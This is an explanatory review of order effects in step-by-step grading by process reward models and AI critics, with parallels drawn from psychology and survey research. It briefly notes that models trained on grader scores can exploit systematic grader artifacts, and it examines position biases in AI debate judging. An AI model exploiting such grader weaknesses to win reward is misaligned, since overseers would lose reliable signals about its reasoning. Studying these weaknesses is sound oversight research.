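# Order effects in step-by-step grading by process reward models and AI graders

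## How step-level grading works and what counts as an order effect

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a written chain of reasoning, usually a language model's solution to a mathematics problem. A general language model prompted to check the steps can do the same job, and researchers then call it a critic. In both cases, the score should depend on whether the step is right. An order effect is a change in the score caused by position or sequence when the step's content and logical support stay the same. Researchers have run few direct tests for order effects in step graders, and most of these tests use open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

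Order effects matter for AI oversight because a correct final answer is weak evidence of sound reasoning. The first studies in this line of research, from 2022 and 2023, used models far weaker than today's. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes a model's solution that reached the right answer by claiming that "there are 2 days in a day". For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected about 800,000 human labels on individual steps. They argued for process supervision, which means training or selecting models by the quality of their steps, because it rewards reasoning people endorse. Uesato and colleagues also argued that if each action is rewarded on its own merits, a model gains nothing from tampering with later feedback. Both arguments assume that the grader scores each step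 on its merits. If order also affects the score, a model could learn to exploit that during training, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models optimised directly on PRM scores do exploit systematic artifacts in them. The flaw could also pass to later graders, since *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes a loop in which PRMs help produce the training data for their successors.

### Traces, steps and graders

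A reasoning trace is the written sequence of steps by which a model goes from a question to an answer, including the line that states the answer. Where one step ends and the next begins depends largely on formatting. Lightman and colleagues trained their generator to put each step on a new line. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, a benchmark of 3,400 annotated solutions, found that some solutions started a new step after every short remark while others put several deductions in one paragraph, so they had a language model divide the text again before human experts annotated it. A step's number in a trace therefore depends partly on where the line breaks fall, and so does any result reported by step position.

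An outcome reward model scores a whole answer once, while a process reward model (PRM) gives a score at the end of every step. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describe outcome reward as zero everywhere before the end of the answer and step-level reward as arriving at each step boundary. The distinction is less clear in practice. When Uesato and colleagues took their outcome model's predictions after each step, these agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels the model had trained on only 77% of the time.

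Some PRMs are discriminative, meaning that a small scoring layer on top of a language model returns a number without an explanation. Others are generative and write an assessment before they give labels. A generative PRM works much like a critic, but it has been trained to grade steps.

The standard test for all of them is first-error detection, in which the grader names the earliest wrong step in a trace or reports that there is none. Zheng and colleagues number the steps from 0 and ask for an index, with −1 for a clean trace. A PRM that outputs scores needs a cut-off, and its answer is the first step whose score falls below it. The benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on traces with an error and accuracy on traces without one, so a grader that flags an error in every trace scores badly. Early open PRMs scored poorly; Math-Shepherd, a 7-billion-parameter model that recurs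 in this literature, averaged 31.5. By September 2026, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) had reported a score of 85.2 for a generative PRM with only 4 billion parameters, in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. It beat two much larger models prompted as critics, GPT-5.4-Instruct (79.4) and Claude-4.7-Opus (79.3), but not o1-mini (87.9).

The test stops at the first error because correctness after that point is hard to define. If a trace computes x = 2 where it should have x = 3, the algebra that follows may be flawless and still lead to a wrong answer. Uesato and colleagues labelled every step from the first major mistake onward as incorrect, since their label means "the steps so far are correct". Lightman and colleagues did not label any steps after the first mistake.

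### What the grader has in front of it

Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, a stress test of PRMs, illustrate their method with a trace short enough to follow by eye. Stripped of its connecting words, it runs:

- s₁: a = 2 × 3 = 6
- s₂: b = 5 − 1 = 4
- s₃: a + b = 10

The first two steps can be swapped, but the third must stay third because it uses both of their results. A dependency graph shows which steps use the results of which earlier ones, and so determines which reorderings are allowed. Here, exactly two orders are allowed.

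A PRM scores step t with a function of the question and the steps up to that point:

rₜ = f(question, s₁, …, sₜ)

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, describe the usual machinery. They join the question and the steps into one text with a separator after each step, run the language model over it once, and take a prediction at each separator. (Their f is the probability of an error, so a high value is bad; in the formula above a high value is good.) The pass is causal, which means that the computation at any point draws only on text that came earlier. Nothing in s₃ can affect the score of s₁. What the model has available when it scores each step therefore depends on the order:

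| Step being scored | Input in the original order | Input after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| a = 6 | question, a = 6 | question, b = 4, a = 6 |
| b = 4 | question, a = 6, b = 4 | question, b = 4 |
| a + b = 10 | question, a = 6, b = 4, a + b = 10 | question, b = 4, a = 6, a + b = 10 |

A critic usually works differently. In the *ProcessBench* set-up it receives the entire solution, reasons about it, and only then names the earliest error. The generative PRM of Fan and colleagues also takes in the whole trace, writes out its thinking, and then produces the step labels one after another. If z stands for that thinking and cₜ for the label on step t, the label comes from something like

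cₜ = g(question, s₁, …, sₙ, z, c₁, …, cₜ₋₁)

Unlike a causal PRM, the grader has the rest of the trace and its own earlier verdicts in its context when it judges a step. The rest of the trace includes the final answer, so a suspicious-looking ending can affect the judgment of an early step.

### From step scores to one score

To choose between whole traces, a user of a PRM needs an aggregation rule that turns the step scores into one number. Four are common. Suppose the three steps above receive 0.95, 0.80 and 0.90:

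| Rule | Formula | Trace score |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | min(r₁, …, rₙ) | 0.80 |
| Product | r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ | 0.684 |
| Mean | (r₁ + … + rₙ) / n | 0.883 |
| Last | rₙ | 0.90 |

Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores and read the product as the probability that every step is correct. They noted that the product slightly penalises longer traces, but that choosing it over the minimum made little difference in their case, with 78.2% accuracy for the product and 77.6% for the minimum. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) also multiplies the scores, Shihab and colleagues average them, and Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaPRM*, present the minimum, the mean and the last score side by side. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses only the last score.

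Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that the best way to combine step scores depended on how the PRM's training labels were made. The last score worked best for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, which are made by completing the solution several times from a given step and counting the correct final answers. These PRMs predict the chance of reaching a correct answer, and the last prediction already takes all the earlier steps into account. For PRMs trained on labels from people or from a language model acting as judge, the product and the minimum of the step scores worked better than the last score.

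Best-of-N selection samples N complete traces for the same question, scores each one with the chosen rule and keeps the one with the highest score. When Lightman and colleagues selected from 1,860 traces per problem, the chosen trace had the right final answer on 78.2% of problems.

The minimum, product and mean don't depend on the order of the step scores. If a trace score computed by one of these rules changes after a reordering, the individual step scores must have changed. The last-step rule uses only the final step's score, so any distortion in that score carries over in full to the trace score.

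### What counts as an order effect

Take any two allowed orders of the same steps. If a step gets a different score in one than in the other, with its wording and its premises unchanged, that is an order effect. In the three-step trace, the sharpest test is the step that cannot move. The sum a + b = 10 stands in third place either way and has the same two premises in front of it, so

f(question, s₁, s₂, s₃) should equal f(question, s₂, s₁, s₃)

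and any gap between them is down to arrangement. The movable steps make a messier test. When a = 6 goes from first place to second, it changes its position and also acquires a neighbour, and a change in its score could come from either. Both would count as order effects, but they call for different remedies.

Much sensitivity to context is not bias. If s₁ is deleted or s₃ is moved to the front, a + b = 10 refers to an undefined a, and its score should fall. If s₁ is changed to a = 5, the sum no longer follows, because 5 + 4 is 9. A grader whose scores did not change in these cases would miss these errors. The definition therefore requires scores to be stable only under reorderings that keep every step after its premises.

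Suppose s₁ wrongly gives a = 5 and the last step correctly continues with a + b = 9. Two graders may label the last step differently because they define "correct" differently, without either showing an order effect. Fan and colleagues formally define a step label as validity given the preceding steps, which seems to make the last step correct. Yet in their worked example, a small Qwen model grades a solution that misapplies a rule about exponents, and marks the final line wrong only because it rests on the faulty one. This difference in definition becomes a measurement problem if an experimenter mistakes it for sensitivity to position.

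Some score changes are harder to classify as order effects. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a PRM, which judges the current step, from a value model, which estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from that point. A value model's score can properly rise as the solution progresses. If b = 4 comes second, only an addition remains, but if it comes first, a multiplication also remains and could go wrong. PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels are partly value models, so some change in the scores of s₁ and s₂ might be defensible as a forecast, even though it misleads anyone who reads the score as a judgment of the step. That defense no longer applies once both steps are written, because the remaining work is then the same in either order.

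Wording can also spoil a comparison. In Shihab and colleagues' full version of the example, s₁ opens with "First" and s₂ with "Independently", so after the swap the second step begins with "First". If a grader gives the swapped trace a lower score, the odd wording may be the reason, and strictly speaking the content has not stayed the same.

A pattern in the scores is not enough by itself to show an order effect. Zhang and colleagues found that four open PRMs, including Math-Shepherd, gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of responses. They interpret this as a drift towards judging outcomes, and they may well be right. But the final step normally contains the answer and could be the most doubtful one, so the figure does not isolate the effect of position. An order effect could also make a grader more accurate. In *ProcessBench*, a large share of first errors in the easier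 problems fall within the first four steps. A grader that scored early steps more harshly for that reason could gain accuracy on the benchmark, but it would still have an order effect because it would score the same sound step differently depending on its position.

### Four ways for order to enter

The most familiar order effect involves the position of an error. Suppose s₁ contains the error 2 × 3 = 5. Swapping the steps moves the error from first to second, so the correct index changes from 0 to 1, but a good grader should catch it equally often in either position. Comparisons are rarely this clean in longer traces, because early and late errors usually differ in difficulty as well as position. If s₁ and s₂ are both wrong, the swap changes which of them is the earliest error, so the grader is right to name a different step.

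A grader can be tested for order effects even on a trace with no errors. If two steps are independent, such as a = 6 and b = 4, swapping them should not change the scores. Shihab and colleagues tested whole-trace scores in the same way.

Earlier verdicts can affect later ones mainly in critics and generative PRMs, because those verdicts remain in their input. A discriminative PRM's input contains the steps but not the scores it gave them. For example, a critic might write that a = 5 is wrong and then judge b = 4, which does not depend on a. If the earlier verdict makes the critic judge b more harshly, that is an order effect, specifically anchoring, which is the pull of a previously seen value or verdict on a later judgment. A harsher verdict on a + b would be legitimate, because the sum uses a.

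The order of candidates can affect grading when a grader compares several traces in one prompt, and the order of rubric items can affect it when the grader works through a list of criteria. Pan and colleagues list position bias, the tendency to favour a particular place in the sequence, among the inherent weaknesses of feedback from AI models. A PRM that scores each trace in a separate pass avoids the problem because its input never contains two candidates. For a critic that compares candidates in one prompt, a remedy is easier to design than it is for steps, because no candidate is a premise of another and they can appear in any order.

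## What psychology and survey research found about order

Researchers have studied order effects for much longer, and measured them far more thoroughly, in people than in AI graders. But each human finding depends on some condition, such as fading memory, tiredness, limited effort or the habit of revising a running opinion, and a language model meets only some of these. When a grader doesn't meet the condition, the human finding is a poor guide to what the grader will do, even if the two patterns look alike.

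Much of this literature distinguishes primacy, the extra influence of what comes first, from recency, the extra influence of what comes last.

### Memory for lists

The standard account of primacy and recency comes from Bennet Murdock's 1962 paper *The Serial Position Effect of Free Recall*. Murdock presented lists of unrelated words to six groups of people, who then wrote down as many words as they could in any order. Three groups had lists of 10, 15 or 20 words at two seconds per word, and the other three had 20, 30 or 40 words at one second per word. According to Simply Psychology's *Serial Position Effect (Glanzer & Cunitz, 1966)*, the 103 participants were students from an introductory psychology course. They recalled the last few words best, and the first three or four better than those in the middle, where recall was roughly flat. The graph of recall against word position is called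 the serial-position curve.

In *Two Storage Mechanisms in Free Recall* (1966), Murray Glanzer and Anita Cunitz showed soldiers lists of 15 words and asked for recall either at once or after 10 or 30 seconds of counting out loud, which kept them from rehearsing. Ten seconds of counting removed most of the recency effect and 30 seconds removed all of it, while recall of the early words hardly changed. In a companion experiment, presenting the words more slowly helped people remember the early and middle words but not the last ones. Glanzer and Cunitz concluded that people recall the early words from long-term memory, having had time to rehearse them, and the last words from a short-term store that soon empties. A 1971 follow-up, *The Primacy Effect in Short Term Memory*, found the same split. List length and the meaningfulness of the material affected recall of the early part of the list,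 and delay affected only the late part.

Later experiments challenged the two-store explanation. In 1974 Robert Bjork and William Whitten put a distracting task before and after every item, including the last. That should have emptied the short-term store, yet the recency effect still appeared. Poltrock and MacLeod (1977), in *Primacy and Recency in the Continuous Distractor Paradigm*, used a similar design, with 15 seconds of distraction before and after each word in a 10-word list. They found primacy only in immediate free recall and in final tests that followed immediate free recall. In people, then, the shape of the curve depends on the spacing of the items and the type of test.

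Both explanations concern what a person can still recall once the list is gone. When a PRM scores step 12 of a trace, however, steps 1 to 11 are still in its input word for word. It can attend to any of them without having rehearsed them, and they don't fade during a delay. An account based on forgetting therefore doesn't carry over unchanged. A model may still make poor use of the text in its input, and a plot of its accuracy by position might even look like Murdock's curve, but the cause would have to lie in what the model learned to attend to. The remedy would also differ, because repeating an early step restores what a person has forgotten but gives a model a second copy of text it already has.

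### First impressions

Solomon Asch found primacy in a task that put almost no load on memory. In one experiment from *Forming Impressions of Personality* (1946), Asch described a person to one group of students as intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn and envious. Another group heard the same words in reverse order. Students who heard "intelligent" first tended to picture an able person with some faults, while those who heard "envious" first tended to picture someone whose faults got in the way of their abilities.

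Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, because six adjectives are easy to remember. Asch proposed instead that people form an impression from the first words and interpret the later ones in light of it. For example, "critical" suggests discernment in someone already known to be intelligent, but spite in someone known to be envious.

Language models plausibly meet this condition, in one respect more strictly than Asch's students did. Because a causal model draws only on earlier text, its representation of "stubborn" can depend on an earlier "intelligent", but its representation of "intelligent" cannot change when "stubborn" arrives. Asch's students could go back and reconsider the first adjective, as can a critic that writes out its reasoning after reading the whole trace, but a PRM that reads its score off a single pass cannot. This is an inference from how the models work, not a measured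 effect. Mathematical steps also leave less room for reinterpretation than adjectives, since a = 6 means the same thing before or after b = 4. The risk is probably greater for steps in loose prose, such as "this is clearly the dominant term", which can be read more or less charitably.

### Question order in surveys

Survey researchers distinguish the order of questions from the order of the answers offered for one question. In their 1981 book *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser reported a well-known example of a question-order effect. They repeated a 1948 experiment in which interviewers asked Americans whether the United States should admit reporters from Communist countries and let them send back the news as they saw it. A companion question asked whether Communist countries should do the same for American reporters. In 1980, 55% of respondents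 agreed to admit the Communist reporters when that question came first, and 75% agreed when it came after the one about American reporters. The gap was wider in 1948, at roughly 37% against 73%.

The usual explanation is a norm of fairness. Once respondents have claimed a right for their own side, they find it awkward to refuse it to the other side. The earlier question has its effect here because people remember it, so the finding is easier to apply to language models than the memory experiments are. A model that answers several questions in one conversation has all its previous answers in its context.

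Experiments on models have found such effects. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), GPT-4o and a Claude model gave substantially different probability estimates depending on whether they estimated likelihoods before or after stating their prior and final beliefs. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), a Gemini model filled in a media-use questionnaire as various Korean respondents, with all the items in one prompt. Shuffling the items raised average ratings by 0.05 to 0.30 on five-point scales. It also cut the panel's average error against the real survey from 16.8 to 14.8 percentage points, but did not change the direction of any overall bias. Neither experiment involved checking steps, but they show that a model can meet the condition behind question-order effects. The nearest equivalent in step grading is a critic that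 writes its verdicts one after another in the same text.

### Response order and limited effort

The direction of response order effects depends on whether people see or hear the options. According to Duffy's *Response Order Effects*, respondents who see a list are generally more likely to pick options near the top (primacy), while those who hear an interviewer read the options aloud are more likely to pick the last ones (recency).

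*An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1987) proposed the first psychological theory of these effects and tested it with data from the 1984 General Social Survey, a large American survey. Interviewers showed people a card listing 13 qualities a child might have and asked which were the most desirable. The order of the list varied between respondents. As the theory predicted, respondents chose a quality more often when it was near the top of the list, and the effect was strongest among those with less cognitive sophistication, as measured by schooling and vocabulary.

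The theory rests on satisficing, which means settling for a good enough answer instead of looking for the best one. *Effects of Stem and Response Order on Response Patterns in Satisfaction Ratings* gives a simple version in which a broadly satisfied respondent takes the first "satisfied" option on the page and reads no further. This produces primacy in lists that people read. When people hear a list, they have little time to think about the early options before the next one arrives, so they think mostly about the last one or two, which are still fresh when the interviewer stops. This produces recency. The theory therefore attributes primacy in read lists mainly to limited effort, and recency in heard lists to both limited effort and fading memory.

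The largest test, *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, covered 548 experiments in Gallup telephone surveys, each on a question with two answers. It found mostly recency, as the theory predicts for heard options. Order effects were most common when the question or its answers were hard to understand, especially among the least educated respondents, and when respondents had already answered many questions, which fits with fatigue. Fatigue also affects whether people answer at all. *Recommender Systems for Democracy* (2025), a study of websites that match voters to parties, found that users skip later questions more often. It then simulated a dishonest platform that puts the questions most favourable to one party first, where more people will answer them.

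Response-order effects in people are often modest, and many early experiments found none. When 6,291 respondents gave opinions on 40 complex issues that were before the US Supreme Court, the order of the options shifted answers by 2.8 percentage points overall. Small language models can be far more sensitive to order. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the answer scale for half the samples from models built on Phi-3-mini, which has fewer than 4 billion parameters, and average answers moved by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. It suggests that the base model's small size may be partly responsible.

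*Architectural Vulnerability and Reliability Challenges in AI Text Annotation* (2025) places survey satisficing and the position bias of language models side by side as parallel phenomena. The behaviour is similar, but the cause is probably not. A model doesn't get tired or bored. Given the same input, it will do the same computation whether it is grading its first trace of the day or its millionth. A long trace may still be harder to grade than a short one, but extra text would be the reason, and a new conversation would remove it entirely, which is not true of a tired respondent. (Human fatigue could still reach a PRM indirectly, if tired annotators labelled the steps that it trained on.)

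Limited effort is a better explanation, at least for a critic. A model that writes out its reasoning can check three steps carefully and accept the rest without checking them. It can also stop at the first step that looks suspicious, much like a survey respondent who takes the first acceptable option. This shortcut is hard to spot in first-error detection because the critic is supposed to stop at the first error. It causes a mistake when the suspicious step is sound and the real error comes later. A discriminative PRM has less opportunity to take shortcuts because it has to score every step.

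Survey research also doesn't show which direction to expect for language models. Under the read-versus-heard rule, we would expect recency because a model takes in text in sequence, as a listener does, but primacy because it can look back at all of the text, as a reader can.

### Anchoring on numbers

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the classic demonstration of anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). Participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number between 0 and 100. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw 10 and 45 in the group that saw 65, although the number was irrelevant to the question and should not have affected the answers. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

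Anchoring has since proved one of psychology's more robust results. The Many Labs project, in which Richard Klein and colleagues (2014) ran the same set of classic experiments on 36 samples of participants, included four anchoring questions about quantities such as the height of Mount Everest and the distance from San Francisco to New York. All four replicated, with larger effects than in the original work. The questions came from a 1995 paper by Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman, which used plainly extreme values as anchors instead of numbers from a wheel. Many Labs is therefore strong evidence for anchoring in general, but weaker evidence that an openly random number influences estimates as much as it did in 1974.

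Why anchoring happens is less settled than whether it happens. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust away from it, but stop too soon. If so, people in a hurry should end up closer to the anchor. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, by Rebholz, Seida and Papenmeier, tested this prediction in four studies with 898 participants and could not confirm it. In the two studies that departed from the classical procedure, anchoring disappeared.

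Anchoring on a value that is still in view does not require forgetting or fatigue, so a model could show it whenever an earlier number stays in its input. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) describes a similar experiment, which kept the current evidence about intensive-care patients fixed and raised the prior risk given to the models from 10% to 90%. The models' own estimates moved by 26.2 percentage points. Unlike the number from the wheel of fortune, a prior risk estimate can contain real information about a patient and deserves some weight. But when a previous judgment led the models to change their estimates, it made them less accurate more often than more accurate, which is hard to defend as a sensible use of the information.

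### The belief-adjustment model

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn built anchoring into a formal theory of order effects in *Order Effects in Belief Updating* (1992). It applies to anyone who takes in evidence piece by piece. After the k-th piece, the person's belief in some hypothesis is

Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ[s(xₖ) − R]

Here Sₖ₋₁ is the belief before the new piece of evidence, which serves as the anchor. The term s(xₖ) is the strength the person assigns to the new evidence xₖ, R is the reference point against which they judge it, and wₖ is the weight of the adjustment. Beliefs run from 0 to 1. If people judge whether each piece counts for or against the hypothesis, which Hogarth and Einhorn call evaluation, R is 0 and s(xₖ) runs from −1 to +1. If people treat each piece as an estimate to average in, R is the current belief Sₖ₋₁, so the same evidence can raise or lower belief depending on the belief's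 current value.

The order effects come from the weight, which depends on the current belief:

- for evidence at or below the reference point, wₖ = αSₖ₋₁
- for evidence above it, wₖ = β(1 − Sₖ₋₁)

The constants α and β, each between 0 and 1, are the person's sensitivity to negative and positive evidence, respectively. Under the contrast assumption, negative evidence lowers a high belief more than a low one, and positive evidence raises a low belief more than a high one. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues describe the negative case in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, saying that the same disconfirming information has more impact when the anchor (the current belief) is larger.

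For example, a person might start undecided at S₀ = 0.5, with both sensitivities at 1, and receive two pieces of evidence of equal strength, +0.5 and −0.5. If the positive piece comes first, belief rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The negative piece then lowers belief in proportion to its current high level, by 0.75 × 0.5, which leaves 0.375. In the reverse order, belief ends at 0.625, above the starting point.

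| Order of evidence | Start | After first piece | After second piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5, then −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| −0.5, then +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 |

In both cases the last piece of evidence has more influence, which is a recency effect. For a positive piece of strength a and a negative piece of strength b, the two final beliefs differ by αβab, whatever the starting point. Here the difference is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Under Bayes's rule it would be zero, because each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds, and the order of multiplication doesn't change the result.

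In this model too, the gap disappears when all the evidence points the same way. Each positive piece multiplies the remaining doubt, 1 − S, by 1 − βs(xₖ), and the order of multiplication doesn't change the result. The theory therefore predicts recency for mixed evidence and no order effect for consistent evidence, if people judge after every piece and their sensitivities stay constant.

Things change when people give only one judgment at the end. If the series is short and simple, Hogarth and Einhorn expect people to anchor on the first piece and make a single adjustment for the rest taken together, so the first piece gets too much weight. If the pieces are complex, people can't hold them all for a final verdict and update as they go, which brings recency back. In long series, people become less sensitive to new evidence as they tire or as their opinion hardens. For mixed evidence, the predictions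 are:

| Series | Judging after each piece | Judging once at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Short, simple pieces | Recency | Primacy |
| Short, complex pieces | Recency | Recency |
| Long | A pull towards primacy | A pull towards primacy |

Experiments on people support the recency prediction. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found significant recency with inconsistent evidence. The effect was larger when the conflicting pieces of evidence were further apart in value, as the term ab implies, and it persisted despite training designed to help participants understand the task. In *Time for an Update* (2024), Schreiner, Quevedo Pütter and Rebholz gave psychological novices a series of fictitious studies with conflicting outcomes, and the most recent outcome influenced their beliefs more than earlier ones did. Jingyan Wang and Ashwin Pananjady, among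 others, have since developed statistical models of how people score a sequence of items.

The table's two columns resemble PRMs, which score after every step, and critics, which usually answer once at the end. This resemblance isn't enough to conclude that PRMs should show recency, because the formula describes a person who carries forward one number, Sₖ₋₁, and no longer consults the evidence behind it. A discriminative PRM has the earlier steps in its input but not its earlier scores, so it doesn't meet the condition as stated, although training could still produce a function that behaves similarly. A generative grader that writes down a running verdict comes closer to meeting it.

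If a grader behaved like this when checking a proof, later correct steps would partly cancel a fatal error. Suppose a step is plainly wrong and counts as −1. With α at 1, belief that the trace is sound falls to 0, as it should. If the next step is correct and worth +0.5, the formula raises belief back to 0.5. Averaging evidence this way may be reasonable when judging someone's character, but one invalid step invalidates a proof, however many valid steps follow it.

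Recent tests of belief updating in language models find order effects, but not in a consistent direction. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) gave a language model the same observations of an unknown function in different orders and recorded its predictions along the way. The model could end up in different states depending on the order, whereas a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for the same task, always ends in the same state.

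*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) placed one short piece of evidence at position 1, 4, 7 or 10 among ten items and filled the other nine positions with neutral padding, always in the same order. It then compared each model's stated belief when the evidence came first with the average for the other three positions. Qwen3 gave the evidence more weight when it came first, with or without written reasoning, and Ibis0 did the same when it answered without reasoning. With reasoning, Ibis0 gave the evidence less weight when it came first, as did Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.6-sol showed no clear effect.

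None of the clear effects fits the belief-adjustment formula applied item by item. In that formula, neutral padding has a value of 0 and doesn't change belief, so a single informative piece should have the same effect anywhere in the list. The largest effect, which matters more for PRMs, came from a classifier version of Ibis0 that, like a discriminative PRM, outputs its judgment without stating a probability in text. The task was weighing scientific evidence, not checking steps, so the result doesn't transfer directly, but it is a reason to doubt that a grader is safe from order effects just because its earlier scores aren't in its input.

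### Human judges of AI debates

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) tested human judges in a setting closer to AI oversight. In AI safety via debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them, in the hope that true claims are easier to defend. The experiment used 369 people and 68 debates that language models had written about four detective stories. In each debate, one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The sides took turns over six speeches, and each participant read one debate and picked a side.

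The study was mainly about rhetorical tricks such as jargon and padding, which shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. The difference by speaking order was larger, with judges right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In debates without tricks, the figures were 75% and 32%.

These numbers are hard to interpret because no story ran in both orders. The correct side, which accused the real culprit, always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two. Liu and colleagues argue that this balance lets them estimate the effect of position without confounding, but with only two stories per order, a difference in difficulty would look exactly like an effect of order. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the two stories where the correct side spoke first, and 51% and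 29% in the other two. Speaking order can't explain the gaps of 6 and 22 points within these pairs, since both stories in a pair had the same order. Differences between the stories may well explain some of the gap between the pairs too. Counterbalancing, or running every story in both orders, would have separated these differences from the effect of order.

If the advantage of speaking first is real, it need not come from forgetting. Judges could reread earlier speeches, and if they had relied on whatever they read most recently, the second speaker should have benefited from having the last word. Asch's explanation fits better. The opening speech sets out the events, and readers interpret the reply in light of it. The belief-adjustment model is less helpful because it predicts primacy for a single verdict on simple material but recency for complex material, and a six-speech argument about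 a theft could count as either.

Liu and colleagues also ran six language models as judges on the same debates, to check that the tricks worked, but did not analyse the models' verdicts for order effects. Their table of verdicts allows a rough comparison. In the four debates without tricks, the human judges chose the first speaker 71% of the time. The six models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, chose the first speaker in 9 of 24 verdicts, or 38%. They were right in 5 of 12 verdicts when the correct side spoke first and in 8 of 12 when it spoke second, the reverse of the human pattern. Twenty-four verdicts on four debates are far too few to show that models prefer the second speaker, but they give no support to the assumption that models share the human preference for the first, even when both judge the same text in the same order.

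## Does the place of an error affect whether it is caught?

In most benchmarks that track the position of errors, step graders catch errors better in some positions than in others. The easier positions depend on the grader and the task, though in 2026 tests with longer traces, early errors were mostly harder to catch. These associations do not yet establish order effects, because errors at the start and end of a trace differ in many ways besides position.

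### Three benchmarks of step graders

For *PRMBENCH*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built 6,216 test items, which average 13.4 steps and have 83,456 step labels in total. They started with correct solutions from Lightman and colleagues' data and had GPT-4o rewrite most of them to include a particular kind of error. They tested 25 models, some of them trained PRMs and others general models prompted as critics. In their chart of accuracy on wrong steps, PRMs such as Math-Shepherd-7B and ReasonEval-7B gradually improve as the error comes later, while proprietary models stay about level. The chart has no printed values, so it doesn't give the size of the improvement.

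*SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also used GPT-4o to plant errors, in 2,995 solutions averaging 8.7 steps. It compared the errors' actual positions with the positions graders reported, again in a chart without numbers. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model prompted as a critic, reported errors at later steps than where they occurred. Math-Shepherd reported them at earlier steps, which Li and colleagues attribute to false alarms on correct early steps. This is compatible with the finding that Math-Shepherd catches late errors more often, because a grader that is better at spotting late errors can still report errors too early if it often flags correct steps before it reaches the real mistake.

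The trend can also depend on the task. In *MPBench*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models, all prompted as critics, on 9,745 items that combine text and images. When the critics scored each step of a finished solution, their performance was fairly flat across error positions and sometimes rose at later ones. When they chose the better of two candidate next steps, their performance fell at later positions. Xu and colleagues suggest that extra context makes critics more confident when they judge a step, whereas a longer search gives errors more chance to accumulate.

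The difference may also have arisen because the critics received the correct final answer in the first task but not in the second. A late error often conflicts directly with that answer, so a critic could find it by comparison without checking the reasoning.

### Newer graders and longer traces

Rahmani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *StepBench*, tested models on everyday procedures from wikiHow instead of mathematics. In each of 6,885 procedures, they replaced one randomly chosen step with a step from another procedure in the same category and asked models to identify the step that didn't belong. Gemini 3 Flash identified it 64.9% of the time when it came first and 77.0% when it came last. The much smaller Qwen3 4B identified it 27.2% and 59.7% of the time, respectively.

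This comparison is cleaner than the earlier ones because the errors are placed at random and are all of one kind. But the position groups still contain different procedures of different lengths, as Rahmani and colleagues warn. Every procedure also contains exactly one wrong step, so a model that defaults to the last step would do well on last-step errors without being any better at recognising them.

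*TrajAudit* (2026) uses much longer traces, many of them over 50 steps, from 102 failed attempts at programming tasks by AI agents. Human annotators marked the earliest decisive mistake in each trace. A diagnostic tool built on one of five language models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, then tried to find that mistake. It succeeded 19–26% of the time when the mistake fell in the first fifth of the trace, and 54–57% when it fell near the middle. When the tool named the wrong step, 81% of the time it chose one after the actual mistake.

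Some of that lateness is expected, because an early error has more steps after it than before it. An error at step 6 of 60 has 5 steps before it and 54 after it, so a random wrong guess would be too late about 92% of the time. But this doesn't explain why the tool found so few early mistakes. *TrajAudit* suggests that an early mistake is often a flawed plan, which leaves no visible change from correct to incorrect behaviour.

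Planted errors may differ from the ones that models make on their own. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using 237 solutions to hard physics questions without adding any errors. Eight models, from Qwen3-32B to the frontier model Fable 5, checked them. On the 107 solutions that contained an error, checks across all eight models named the exact step 26% of the time, an earlier step 15% and a later step 21%, and missed the error 38% of the time.

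Yeadon and colleagues then gave the models the correct final answer. Misses fell to 17%, but flags placed after the true error rose from 21% to 35%. The solutions were the same, so access to the answer must have caused the change. This supports the suspicion that such access affects Xu and colleagues' results on error position.

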